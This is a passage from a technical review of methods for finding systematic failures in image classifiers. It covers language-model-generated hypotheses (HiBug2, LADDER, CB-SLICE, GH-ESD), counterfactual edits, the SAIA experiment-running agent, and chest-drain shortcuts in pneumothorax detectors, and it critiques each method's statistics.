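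Their own claim that these networks mainly rely on local shape also needs some care. By their measurements, the filter left about half of the texture in the images, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the difference between 80% and 28% must partly reflect how much each method removed. They also chose most of the test images from those on which a ResNet-50 was most confident. The results varied by image type. Models for ordinary photos relied most on shape, while those for medical images put more weight on colour and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

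## Hypotheses written by language models: HiBug2, LADDER and CB-SLICE

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the descriptions after looking at images that a tool had already grouped. Domino returns a phrase with each group, but it also forms the group first. Several newer tools start with the words. A language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, names features that might matter, and the software then measures how well the classifier performs on images labelled as having each feature. Every group therefore comes with a description, but the images fit it only if the model that labelled them was right.

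### Listing features and counting errors

HiBug2 uses a GPT model to propose attributes, such as object colour, and tags, which are the values an attribute can take, such as "white". It finds attributes tied to quirks of the dataset by prompting the model to describe how pairs of images differ. It finds attributes that make the task hard in general by prompting for features that would make two similar classes difficult to distinguish. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole. The model then drafts a list of tags for each attribute, extends it using some of the validation images, and gives every image one tag per attribute, with "not visible" as an option.

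The program then searches combinations of tags. Adding a tag to a combination can never increase the number of matching images, although it can raise or lower the classifier's accuracy. HiBug2 can therefore drop any combination with fewer than 10 images, along with every more specific version of it. It builds three-tag combinations only from two-tag combinations that survived, which made the search about 115 times faster than checking every combination. It then discards combinations on which the classifier does better than on a broader group that contains them. A remaining combination counts as a failure if the classifier's performance on it is more than 0.2 below the overall figure.

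*HiBug2* tests this on five bear classes from ImageNet, including teddy bears, with 850 photos per class. It reports 1,086 failing three-tag groups for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model that handles images and text. The ResNet-18 confused white teddy bears that weren't holding anything with polar bears. BLIP tended to label black bears as sloth bears when the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo fence. *HiBug2* also reports thousands of failing groups each for models that locate people's joints and models that detect cars and pedestrians.

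These counts are hard to interpret. If the ResNet-18 was about 78% accurate on the 4,250 photos, as it was on the test photos in a later repair experiment, it made about 935 errors (calculated here, as are the other figures below without a named source). That is fewer than the number of failing groups, so the groups must overlap heavily. Some are probably also due to chance. A group of 10 photos fails if the classifier gets 5 or fewer right, which would happen about 5% of the time even if the classifier were 78% accurate on every kind of bear. The search includes no significance test, and it measures each group's accuracy on the same photos it searched.

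### Failures that nobody has measured

HiBug2 also predicts failures that the validation images don't show. One method takes a known failure, such as white, sitting teddy bears, and replaces one tag with the tag whose CLIP text embedding is closest, so "white" might become "cream". This assumes that similar words describe similar failures. The other method asks GPT for tag combinations likely to cause errors. GPT gets no information about the classifier, so it would make the same kind of predictions for any classifier trained on the task.

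A measured group has at least 10 labelled images behind it, whereas a predicted group is only a hypothesis until somebody collects images that fit it. The designers report the models' average performance on the predicted groups:

| Method | Bear classification | Locating joints | Detecting cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping a tag | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Asking GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

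The averages are all worse than the models' overall performance, so the predictions point towards harder images. But for the bears, neither average reaches the drop of 0.2 that HiBug2 requires of a measured failure. An average over many predicted groups also doesn't show how many are real failures, because a few very bad groups among many harmless ones could produce the same figure.

In the repair experiment, adding 500 photos chosen from the worst groups raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. Photos chosen with the older HiBug raised it to 83.2%, and random photos raised it to 81.7%. The gain from random photos was thus nearly two thirds of the gain from photos chosen from the worst groups.

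### How wrong labels distort a gap

Nobody corrected the tags in these experiments. The program checks that each tag is on the allowed list, but not whether a bear tagged "sitting" is sitting. The designers argue that occasional mistakes hardly matter because a few misplaced images don't change a group's average. That is true when the mistakes are few relative to the group's size and unrelated to the classifier's errors.

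Suppose a dataset has 1,000 giraffe photos. The labelling model tags 80% of the night photos as "night", but also 5% of the daytime photos. The classifier is 90% accurate on the daytime photos.

| Situation | Night photos | Accuracy at night | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common blindspot | 100 | 50% | 36 points | 22 points |
| Rare blindspot | 20 | 50% | 39 points | 9 points |
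| No blindspot, but the wrongly tagged photos are hard | 100 | 90% | 0 points | 22 points |

In the first two cases, wrongly tagged photos shrink the accuracy gap, as in the earlier examples of machine labelling. The "night" group in the first case holds 80 night photos and 45 daytime ones. Accuracy on it is 64%, compared with 86% on all giraffes. In the second case, the group holds 16 night photos and 49 daytime ones.

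The third case is more worrying. The labelling model has mistaken 45 murky daytime photos for night photos, and the classifier gets only 13 of them right. The measured gap is the same as for the real blindspot, although the classifier is just as good at night as by day. This is plausible because a blurred or dim photo can confuse both models. If a person removed the daytime photos from the group, accuracy on the rest would be 50% in the first case and 90% in the third.

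Combining tags makes the problem worse. If each tag is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a group defined by three tags will miss about 27% of the images that belong in it.

An experiment in *GH-ESD* suggests that the choice of labelling model can matter a lot. It used NICO++, a set of photos of animals, plants and transport in different settings. When SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, was used to match images to hypotheses, precision-at-10 was 0.51. It was 0.69 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, and 0.71 with GPT-4o. Changing the language model that wrote the hypotheses moved the score only between 0.67 and 0.69.

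### LADDER: hypotheses drawn from captions and reports

HiBug2 can only find failures that its list of tags can express. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) instead has a language model reason from sentences. In one demonstration, every image of a class has a yellow box to the left of a red one. The language model could not tell from the boxes' colours alone that the classifier relies on their order, but it can infer this from captions that mention their positions.

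LADDER begins by fitting a linear map $\pi$ that converts the classifier's activations $\Phi(x)$ into the embedding space of CLIP or a medical equivalent. For one class, it then subtracts the average converted activation of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones:

$$\Delta = \text{mean of } \pi(\Phi(x)) \text{ over correct images} - \text{mean of } \pi(\Phi(x)) \text{ over errors}$$

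LADDER retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences whose text embeddings best match $\Delta$. These should describe what the correctly classified images have and the errors lack. A captioning model wrote the sentences for everyday photos, but those for one set of chest X-rays came from another hospital's radiology reports, so the sentences need not describe the images under test. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and returns hypotheses of the form "the classifier is biased toward" some attribute, each with five test sentences.

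To test a hypothesis, LADDER averages the embeddings of its test sentences into one vector $t_H$ and scores each image by $s_H(x) = \langle \pi(\Phi(x)), t_H \rangle$. A higher score means the image matches the sentences better. LADDER treats images that score below a threshold as lacking the attribute, and confirms the hypothesis if their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above the class's error rate.

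This test is partly circular. Because the score is linear, the average score of the correctly classified images minus that of the misclassified images equals $\langle \Delta, t_H \rangle$. LADDER picked its sentences because they match $\Delta$, and the test sentences are likely to resemble them. Misclassified images will therefore tend to score low even if they show the attribute. New images would not remove the problem, because the score would still come from the activations that determine the classifier's answer.

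Chest X-ray results show how large the effect might be. The classifier detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and many patients with the condition already have a chest tube to treat it. Ghosh and colleagues report that the classifier finds about 98% of cases with a tube and 31% of those without, apparently using LADDER's score to separate the two groups. In their repair experiments, which use separate annotations of the tubes, the same type of classifier scores 60.3% on patients without one. The 31% and 60.3% figures may come from different images or cut-offs, but circularity would also make the first figure lower. The blindspot would be real either way, but its size is uncertain.

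Their test on mammogram records avoids this problem because the classifier plays no part in assigning patients to groups. They gave the language model a table of details about correctly classified cancer patients, such as age and imaging settings, and checked its hypotheses against the recorded values. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10 points between two ways of encoding pixel brightness.

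LADDER's main evaluation compares it with Domino and FACTS on three everyday datasets and three medical ones. FACTS is a 2023 tool that first trains the classifier to exaggerate its shortcuts. On the medical images, LADDER's precision-at-10 was about 50% higher than the baselines'. That score evaluates the images in a group, not the wording of a hypothesis. To assess the wording, the researchers only highlighted hypotheses that matched known shortcuts, such as water behind water birds. The paper says that domain experts validate the biases before any repair and describes this step as subjective, but its main results don't include how many hypotheses the experts rejected.

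### CB-SLICE: tracing errors to named concepts

HiBug2 and LADDER rely on an outside model to name the features, and the classifier may not use those features. CB-SLICE avoids the outside model by working only with concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict whether each concept on a fixed list is present, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the class from those predictions alone. When the class is wrong, the classifier either mispredicted a concept or predicted the wrong class from correct concepts.

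CB-SLICE starts from the misclassified validation images and asks which concepts could have changed the answer. For concept $i$, it computes

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat y)$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present and $\hat y$ the predicted class probabilities. The terms $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the class probabilities after forcing the concept to be absent or present, and $D$ measures how far they move from the original. The tool keeps the concepts with the highest average scores for each class. One weakness is that the weights come from the classifier's own confidence. If it is 99% sure of a concept that is really absent, the correction to "absent" gets a weight of only 0.01, so a confident mistake may score lower than a harmless uncertainty.

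The tool then clusters the misclassified images by their predictions for the selected concepts. Extra terms favour groups whose images share both their true and predicted concepts. Finally, the tool describes each group by the concepts that, when changed, would most often move an image out of it.

One group in *CB-SLICE* contains land birds that the classifier called water birds, in photos with water in the background. The classifier gets about 80% of land birds on water right, so "land birds on water" is too broad a description of the group. The group's errors come mainly from wrong predictions of "medium size", and about 94% of the birds labelled as medium-sized in the dataset are water birds. In another case, the task was to add two handwritten digits, and the training images of two 1s were usually red. When two 1s appeared in another colour, the model predicted every concept correctly,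 including both digits, but gave the wrong sum because it had rarely seen that combination.

The designers compared the tools on four datasets with known blindspots. The table gives precision-at-10 for concept bottleneck models whose two stages the designers trained together.

| Dataset | Known blindspots | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
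| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| MNIST-Sum | Two 1s that aren't red, two 2s | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

CB-SLICE has a large advantage in this comparison. Its concept lists already contain the words needed to describe the blindspots, including the backgrounds, the hair colour, the makeup and the colour red. It also uses the true concept labels of the validation images, which Domino does not have. The paper's second measure divides by the size of the returned group, so it measures how pure the group is, although it sounds like the share of a known blindspot that the tool recovered. A tool could score well on it while missing most of a blindspot.

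CB-SLICE can't be applied to an ordinary classifier, which has no layer of named concepts. A developer could train a concept bottleneck model on the same data, but it might not fail on the same images as the original. The concept labels also have to be accurate and complete enough to describe the failure. The designers assessed groups that matched no known blindspot only qualitatively, by comparing example keywords with those from Domino and another tool. Changing a concept prediction shows that the class prediction depends on it, but the "medium size" prediction, for example, may depend on something in the photo other than size.

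### Checking descriptions against an answer key

The GH-ESD researchers, who work at Apple, built a benchmark for judging descriptions of model failures. They collected errors from four object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 street scenes, everyday photos and pictures of faces. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and wrote 42 descriptions of failures, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects in the images to the descriptions. This is much more human checking than in the other three evaluations, although the annotators were building the benchmark, not checking the tool's output.

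GH-ESD gets some hypotheses from a language model, which lists likely failures from a short description of the task. It gets others by having models caption regions of sample images and turn recurring features into sentences. The tool then keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as objects fit it better. On the detection part of the benchmark, its precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for an adapted version of FACTS. Over the top five images, it scored 0.78 and HiBug2 scored 0.77 when both used the same language model. For segmentation it scored 0.81, with no baseline for comparison.

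The hypotheses written from the task description alone scored 0.62, and those drawn from the images alone scored 0.21. A language model that knows how object detectors usually fail can therefore do about as well on this benchmark as HiBug2 without seeing the images. The benchmark may favour such general knowledge, because the experts wrote their descriptions from the pooled errors of several common models. It also replaces every error that fits none of the descriptions with the correct answer, so a tool has no stray errors to mistake for a pattern.

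To judge the descriptions themselves, the researchers used Gemini-2.5-Pro to check whether each one matched an entry in the key. Of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, 74% matched, and they covered 90% of the known failures. HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched, covering 71% of the failures. A developer using HiBug2 would have to sort through more than 2,300 false leads. The comparison favours GH-ESD, though, because Gemini-2.5-Pro also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, and a model may match its own phrasing to the key more readily than a list of tags. The trend test improved the balance of precision and recall by only 3.7% on average compared with a simple threshold on the error rate.

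GH-ESD also scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the older benchmarks, but the prompts helped. The Waterbirds prompt described how the dataset's makers had pasted the birds onto different backgrounds. The NICO++ prompt listed the six settings in which the objects appear, which are the features the tool was supposed to discover.

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the dataset has the same name. In *GH-ESD*, which copies earlier results, Domino scores 1.00 on Waterbirds and LADDER 0.86, although Ghosh and colleagues found LADDER ahead of Domino in all their experiments. In *CB-SLICE*, Domino scores 0.53 on the same benchmark with an ordinary network. *CB-SLICE* replaced the usual validation images, in which birds appear equally often on both backgrounds, with a sample from the training set. This left few examples of the blindspots to find.

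To repair a detector, GH-ESD retrained it with extra weight on images that fit the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle photos. But the weighted retraining also used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain part of the difference.

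## Does the described feature cause the errors? Tests with edited and generated images

An accurate description can still leave the cause of the errors unclear. Plumb and colleagues couldn't tell whether the classifier fails on cups in sports stadiums and ties in photos of buses because the setting misleads it or because the objects are too small. If a cup is 30 pixels wide in a photo 640 pixels wide, it is only about 10 pixels wide after the software shrinks the photo to 224 pixels (calculated here, like the other figures below without a named source). For the cups, they also wondered whether the network's architecture might be the cause.

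Any of these explanations could explain lower accuracy on cups in stadiums, but the stadium is the cause in only one of them. The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Collecting photos of cups in unusual places would help if the setting causes the errors, and giving the classifier larger images would help if the cups are too small in the images.

### Changing one feature at a time

More photos of cups in stadiums won't separate the two explanations, since nearly all of them will show small cups. An analyst can separate them by editing the photos. Pasting the cup from the original photo into the shrunken one makes it 30 pixels wide and leaves the stadium in place. Pasting the small cup into a kitchen changes the setting and leaves the size alone. Suppose the classifier's average confidence that the photo contains a cup comes out as follows (numbers invented here):

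| | Stadium | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Cup 10 pixels wide | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cup 30 pixels wide | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Moving the cup to a kitchen adds 0.10 at either size, while enlarging it adds 0.55 in either setting, so "small cups" would be the better explanation of the failure. A table like this would also show if the setting mattered only for small cups, as it might if the classifier relies on the scene when it can't make out the object.

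If $h(x_i)$ is the classifier's confidence on photo $i$ and $x_i'$ the edited version of the photo, the effect of an edit over $n$ photos is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, h(x_i') - h(x_i) \,\big]$$

Comparing each photo with an edited copy keeps lighting, camera and everything else the same, including things nobody thought to list. This works only if the edit changes nothing but the feature. Cropping a photo of a cup in a stadium to enlarge the cup, for instance, would also cut away most of the stadium.

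An edit can also help explain a known accuracy gap, such as the one for tennis rackets in the first section. Plumb and colleagues used SPIRE to hide the people in photos that also contained a racket, which changed the model's answer about the racket 63% of the time. If the model was 86.6% accurate on these photos before the edit, as it was on racket photos with people in general, its accuracy afterward must be between about 24% and 50%, depending on how many of the changes turned a miss into a detection. Its accuracy on real racket photos without people, 41.2%, is within that range, so reliance on people could explain the whole gap.

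They also show that a heatmap is a poor substitute for editing the image. For one photo, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the model's answer suggested that the model was ignoring the player. But when they removed the player, the model no longer found the racket, and when they removed the racket instead, it still reported one.

Statistics about the training data can't replace these tests either. In COCO, 54% of the photos with a toothbrush include a person, the same share as in all photos, yet hiding the person changed the model's answer about the toothbrush at least 40% of the time. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues built training sets in which two objects appeared together almost always or almost never. For 5 of 13 pairs, a near-perfect correlation did little or no harm to accuracy on a balanced mix of photos. They conclude that a correlation is neither sufficient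 nor necessary for a model to rely on a feature.

The toothbrush result may have another explanation, though. SPIRE hides a person behind a grey box, which may also remove the hand and mouth that show what the toothbrush is, and a photo with a large grey box is unlike anything in the training data. To keep the grey box from becoming a clue when a model is retrained on edited photos, SPIRE is designed to add as many with the object as without it. A test for reliance needs a similar precaution. The analyst can cover an equally large patch of background and subtract any change this causes from the change caused by hiding the person.

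### An earlier search with generated images

Image generators made it possible to test features that nobody can easily cut out or paste in. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, described a search that needed no test set at all. They had Imagen, a text-to-image model, produce "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" many times over and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. Flamingo, a model that can describe images, captioned those that the classifier got wrong. Each caption $z$ then served as a prompt for new images, and counted as a failure description for the class $y$ if

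$$P(\text{error} \mid z, y) > P(\text{error} \mid y)$$

Finally, they tried each sentence of the caption by itself to find the shortest version that still caused errors. For flies, that was "it is on a flower".

| Prompt | Any error | Named error |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% (bee) |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% (bee) |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% (chainlink fence) |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% (chainlink fence) |

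The classifier was 497 times as likely to call a fly a bee when the prompt placed the fly on a flower. But it made no serious error on about 96% of those images, and the gap in accuracy was less than 4 points, far below the margins other researchers use to define a blindspot. Measuring such rare errors took 1.4 million generated images for plain flies alone, more than any photo collection could easily supply.

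Wiles and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on the image generator, Imagen. On images from DALL·E 2, the classifier mislabeled none of 30 plain flies as bees, but 9 of 30 flies on flowers ($p \approx 0.002$ by Fisher's exact test). With photos from Google Images, the counts were 0 and 2 out of 30 for flies ($p \approx 0.49$), and 0 and 4 out of 30 for crayfish mislabeled as chainlink fences ($p \approx 0.11$). Both differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. They also tested 36 other failures on five classifiers, using up to 100 web photos for each prompt. Six of these errors were more common on photos that fit the description. The other 30 never occurred, with or without the described feature. They suggest that there were too few photos.

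Some of the errors may also come from the generator. Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts, which is twice the rate at which the classifier mistook flies on flowers for bees. If Imagen sometimes draws a bee instead of a fly when the prompt mentions a flower, the classifier's correct answer is counted as an error. The mix of generated images can also be unrealistic. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature.

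The search also missed some descriptions that cause more errors. For Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards, it returned "the background is green", which raised the overall error rate from 0.11% to 0.64%. When the researchers wrote their own description, a cat walking in snow, the error rate was 8.15%. *PromptAttack*, a method from *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), instead generates images for combinations of features from a list fixed in advance. It covers the list reliably but can't find failures outside it.

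### An agent that runs its own experiments

In HiBug2 and LADDER, language models propose descriptions but don't design experiments to test them. SAIA, the agent that Li and colleagues introduced in October 2025, does both. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images, and works by writing short Python programs. From these it can:

- get the tested model's score for any image;
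- fetch the real ImageNet photos with the highest scores for the object in question;
- generate images from a text prompt;
- edit an image by instruction, such as changing the colour of a suit;
- ask another model to describe images or summarise what they share.

The agent lists hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and revises the list after seeing the scores. The model that describes individual images does not receive the hypotheses, which should limit confirmation bias. Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes twenty image prompts to test it. All twenty include the object, but only ten include the supposed feature. If the conclusion is right, the images with the feature should score high and the others low. If the average scores of the two sets aren't far enough apart, the agent studies the exceptions and starts another round. In one run, it first concluded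 that a teddy-bear detector gave higher scores in educational settings. It then found that images of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, and narrowed its hypothesis accordingly. The agent usually stopped after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on the 130 models with built-in flaws described in the section on SpotCheck. The 18 types of flaw include reliance on the object's colour or material, its setting, and the age or sex of the person using it. Some are deliberately unusual, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. The study compared SAIA with three baselines. One described the model's highest-scoring images without running experiments, another ran experiments but skipped the second stage, and the third ran ten copies of the second baseline and kept the best answer.

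The main measure, predictiveness, is the share of 20 newly generated images for which a description correctly predicts whether the score will be high or low. SAIA's predictiveness rose over successive rounds and ended above that of all three baselines. It was lower for the unusual flaws, which Li and colleagues attribute to the language model's prior beliefs. But SAIA's second stage optimises nearly the same quantity, so this comparison favours it. In a more independent test, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true flaw. When the flaw was strong, it chose SAIA's description over each baseline's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference.

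The second stage helped most on five extra models that needed two features at once, such as a bench that is both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both features in four of the five, while the baseline without a second stage found both in none. The benchmark still favours SAIA in one respect, because many of the hidden flaws are preferences for a colour or a setting and SAIA's instructions describe similar flaws. The instructions mention contextual and demographic biases and give as examples a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers beaches.

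Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. They tested YOLOv8 on street scenes. The agent concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours certain views of cyclists. The researchers then compared average scores for images with and without each feature, using generated images and real photos.

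| Model and object | Feature | Generated: with / without | Real: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences have the predicted sign, which Li and colleagues regard as strong support, but their sizes are less consistent. On real photos, the difference shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and doubles from 0.21 to 0.42 for pedestrians. They don't report the number of photos or the spread of the scores.

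The comparison on real photos has the same problem as the cups. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk may be farther from the camera or partly hidden by parked cars, and either could lower the detector's score. To test the effect of the crosswalk alone, an analyst would have to paint it out of a photo and leave the pedestrian untouched. SAIA has an editing tool for this kind of test, but neither the second stage nor the check on real photos compares edited versions of the same image.

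### When an edit changes several things at once

Generated images have the same weakness as real ones if the generator has learned which features go together. A prompt for a teacher in a classroom may also produce a blackboard, a more formal jacket and a pointing hand. SAIA examined a model that favoured benches that were either wooden or on a beach, and reported a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", presumably because such benches are often wooden.

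Li and colleagues tested how well the agent handles a faulty image generator. When they replaced half of its prompts with blank ones, the agent detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and worked around it. They also gave it a tie detector that relied on a man wearing the tie, and varied how often the generator drew a man when the prompt asked for "a person". The agent found the detector's flaw at every setting, but needed more rounds when the generator drew men more often. Even the unaltered generator had this bias, almost always drawing a man for "a person wearing a tie".

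Editing an existing photo preserves more of it than generating a new image does, but editing models also learn correlations from their training data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a portrait-editing method that removed makeup but kept long hair when the target was "male", because makeup tracks sex more closely than long hair does in its training portraits. An analyst who used these edits might conclude that a classifier relies on sex when it actually relies on lipstick. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a single edit with some older methods can change hair colour, gender and makeup together. That paper proposes a method that adjusts one learned concept at a time.

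An edit can also be too subtle. Neural networks sometimes change their prediction after small alterations that are meaningless to people, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that such a change in prediction gives no information about the concepts the model relies on.

The most direct safeguard is to have people look at the edited images. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators checked whether each edited face showed the intended change and whether the other attributes had stayed the same. The second check requires judgment, because the study's definition allows other attributes to change if the edited attribute causes the change. For example, turning a street scene from day to night should darken the sky and may also turn on the street lamps. The lamps should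 stay off if the analyst wants to know whether darkness causes the errors, but they should probably come on if the question is how the classifier handles real nights.

### Reliance without a blindspot

A classifier can rely on a feature without having a blindspot. Suppose a classifier reports a giraffe whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, and removing the trees behind a giraffe lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.80. The trees affect its confidence, but it still reports the giraffe. SAIA's findings on CLIP may also show reliance without a blindspot. CLIP picks whichever label best matches the image, so a drop of 0.04 in its score for "scientist" causes an error only if another label is close behind. Li and colleagues measured scores, not accuracy, so the CLIP results don't show a blindspot. The YOLOv8 results are stronger evidence of one, since an average score of 0.07 for pedestrians without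 a crosswalk suggests that the detector misses many of them.

Reliance on a feature can also be appropriate. Any good zebra classifier will change its answer if somebody paints over the stripes. SPIRE's users therefore decide which of the patterns it finds are spurious, and Li and colleagues leave it to practitioners to judge whether a dependency is harmful.

Removing a confirmed reliance may not close the accuracy gap. Plumb and colleagues retrained the COCO classifier on edited photos to weaken the 29 patterns that SPIRE had found. Its average precision on balanced mixes of photos rose from 46.2 to 47.3, but the average difference in recall between photos with and without the other object shrank by only 14%. Retraining may have removed only part of the reliance, or the photos without the other object may be harder for other reasons, such as the target object being smaller or partly hidden.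 Repeating the hiding test on the retrained classifier would help distinguish these explanations. If its answers no longer change when the other object is hidden, something else must explain the remaining gap.

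## Hidden failures in chest X-ray classifiers

A medical image classifier can learn to detect the treatment for a disease instead of the disease itself. In LADDER's test on pneumothorax (collapsed lung), the misleading feature was the chest tube that doctors often insert to drain air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, and a classifier that relies on it will recognise patients who have already been treated but may miss the others.

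### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a copy of a well-known classifier trained on data from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Without using a discovery tool, a radiologist looked through the classifier's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as with or without a drain, so that the two groups could be compared across all cases, not only the errors.

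The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random X-ray with a pneumothorax higher than a random X-ray without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% | 0.60 |

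The sensitivity column gives the share of pneumothoraces the classifier finds when its threshold is low enough that it also flags half of the X-rays without one. At that threshold, it misses 15% of the untreated cases and 1% of the treated ones. Sensitivity is 9 points lower for untreated cases than for the whole class. That gap wouldn't count as a blindspot even under the 10-point margin that Domino's designers use, but a fixed margin is a poor guide here because a missed pneumothorax can be fatal.

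The positive predictive value, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, exaggerates the difference between treated and untreated cases. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothoraces. If the same false alarms count against both groups, a classifier that found treated and untreated cases equally often would have a positive predictive value of about 0.69 on untreated cases when it had 0.90 on treated ones, because there are fewer untreated cases. This figure and those below without a named source were calculated for this report.

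The published figures also don't quite fit together. If both groups are compared with the same X-rays without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC is a weighted average,

$$\text{AUC} = s \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{drain}} + (1-s) \cdot \text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}$$

where $s$ is the share of cases with a drain. With $s = 0.8$ the overall figure would be about 0.91, and it takes a share of about 60% to give 0.87. The share may be wrong, or the groups may have had different comparison images. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't depend on the answer.

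The untreated cases matter more because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and, according to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, is at almost no risk of harm from the pneumothorax. A hospital that uses a classifier to decide which X-rays radiologists read first needs it to find the untreated cases, but the overall score mostly reflects the treated ones.

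The researchers tested whether simple clustering could find the same failure. They clustered the classifier's activations for the pneumothorax images and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. The same method failed on a collection of bone X-rays. The classifier did much worse on degenerative joint disease than on abnormal images overall (an AUC of 0.76 against 0.91), but the disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that such clusters would be useful in practice, and suggested that hospitals might have to keep relying on slow human review.

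### Ruling out size as the explanation

The drain may not cause the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them, so a classifier that ignored drains could still do worse on untreated patients.

In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich university hospital. For the 760 images with a pneumothorax, they recorded its size and whether the patient had a chest tube. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side only, the pneumothorax was under 1 cm wide in 40% of those with a tube and 41% of those without, and over 2 cm wide in 28% and 32%. Size therefore can't explain a gap in detection between these two groups.

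| Algorithm | Pneumothorax with tube (AUC) | Pneumothorax without tube (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1, public training images, outlines for 47% of pneumothoraces | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Algorithm 2, images from public sources and clinics, outlines for all pneumothoraces | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The gap remained, and AUCs were also lower when the comparison patients, who had no pneumothorax, had a tube. For some combinations of patients, an algorithm trained on public images could no longer tell the two groups apart. A classifier that used only the lung should be much less sensitive to tubes in the comparison group, so these results are good evidence that the classifiers relied on tubes, although nobody tested this by editing tubes out of the X-rays.

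Algorithm 2 learned from images in which people had outlined the collapsed lung's edge, and its gap was about a third as large. Rueckel and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the outlines. But algorithm 2 was also trained on images from new clinics, including a few from the hospital that supplied the test images, so the comparison can't show how much the outlines contributed.

A commercial classifier may not have this blindspot. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner (2021), tested one that detects up to 124 findings. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and its performance was statistically non-inferior in every subgroup, including those defined by drains. The study treated only AUC differences above 0.05 as clinically significant, which is lenient for a model this good. A drop from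 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple how often the classifier ranks an X-ray without pneumothorax above one with it.

### Discovery tools on chest X-rays

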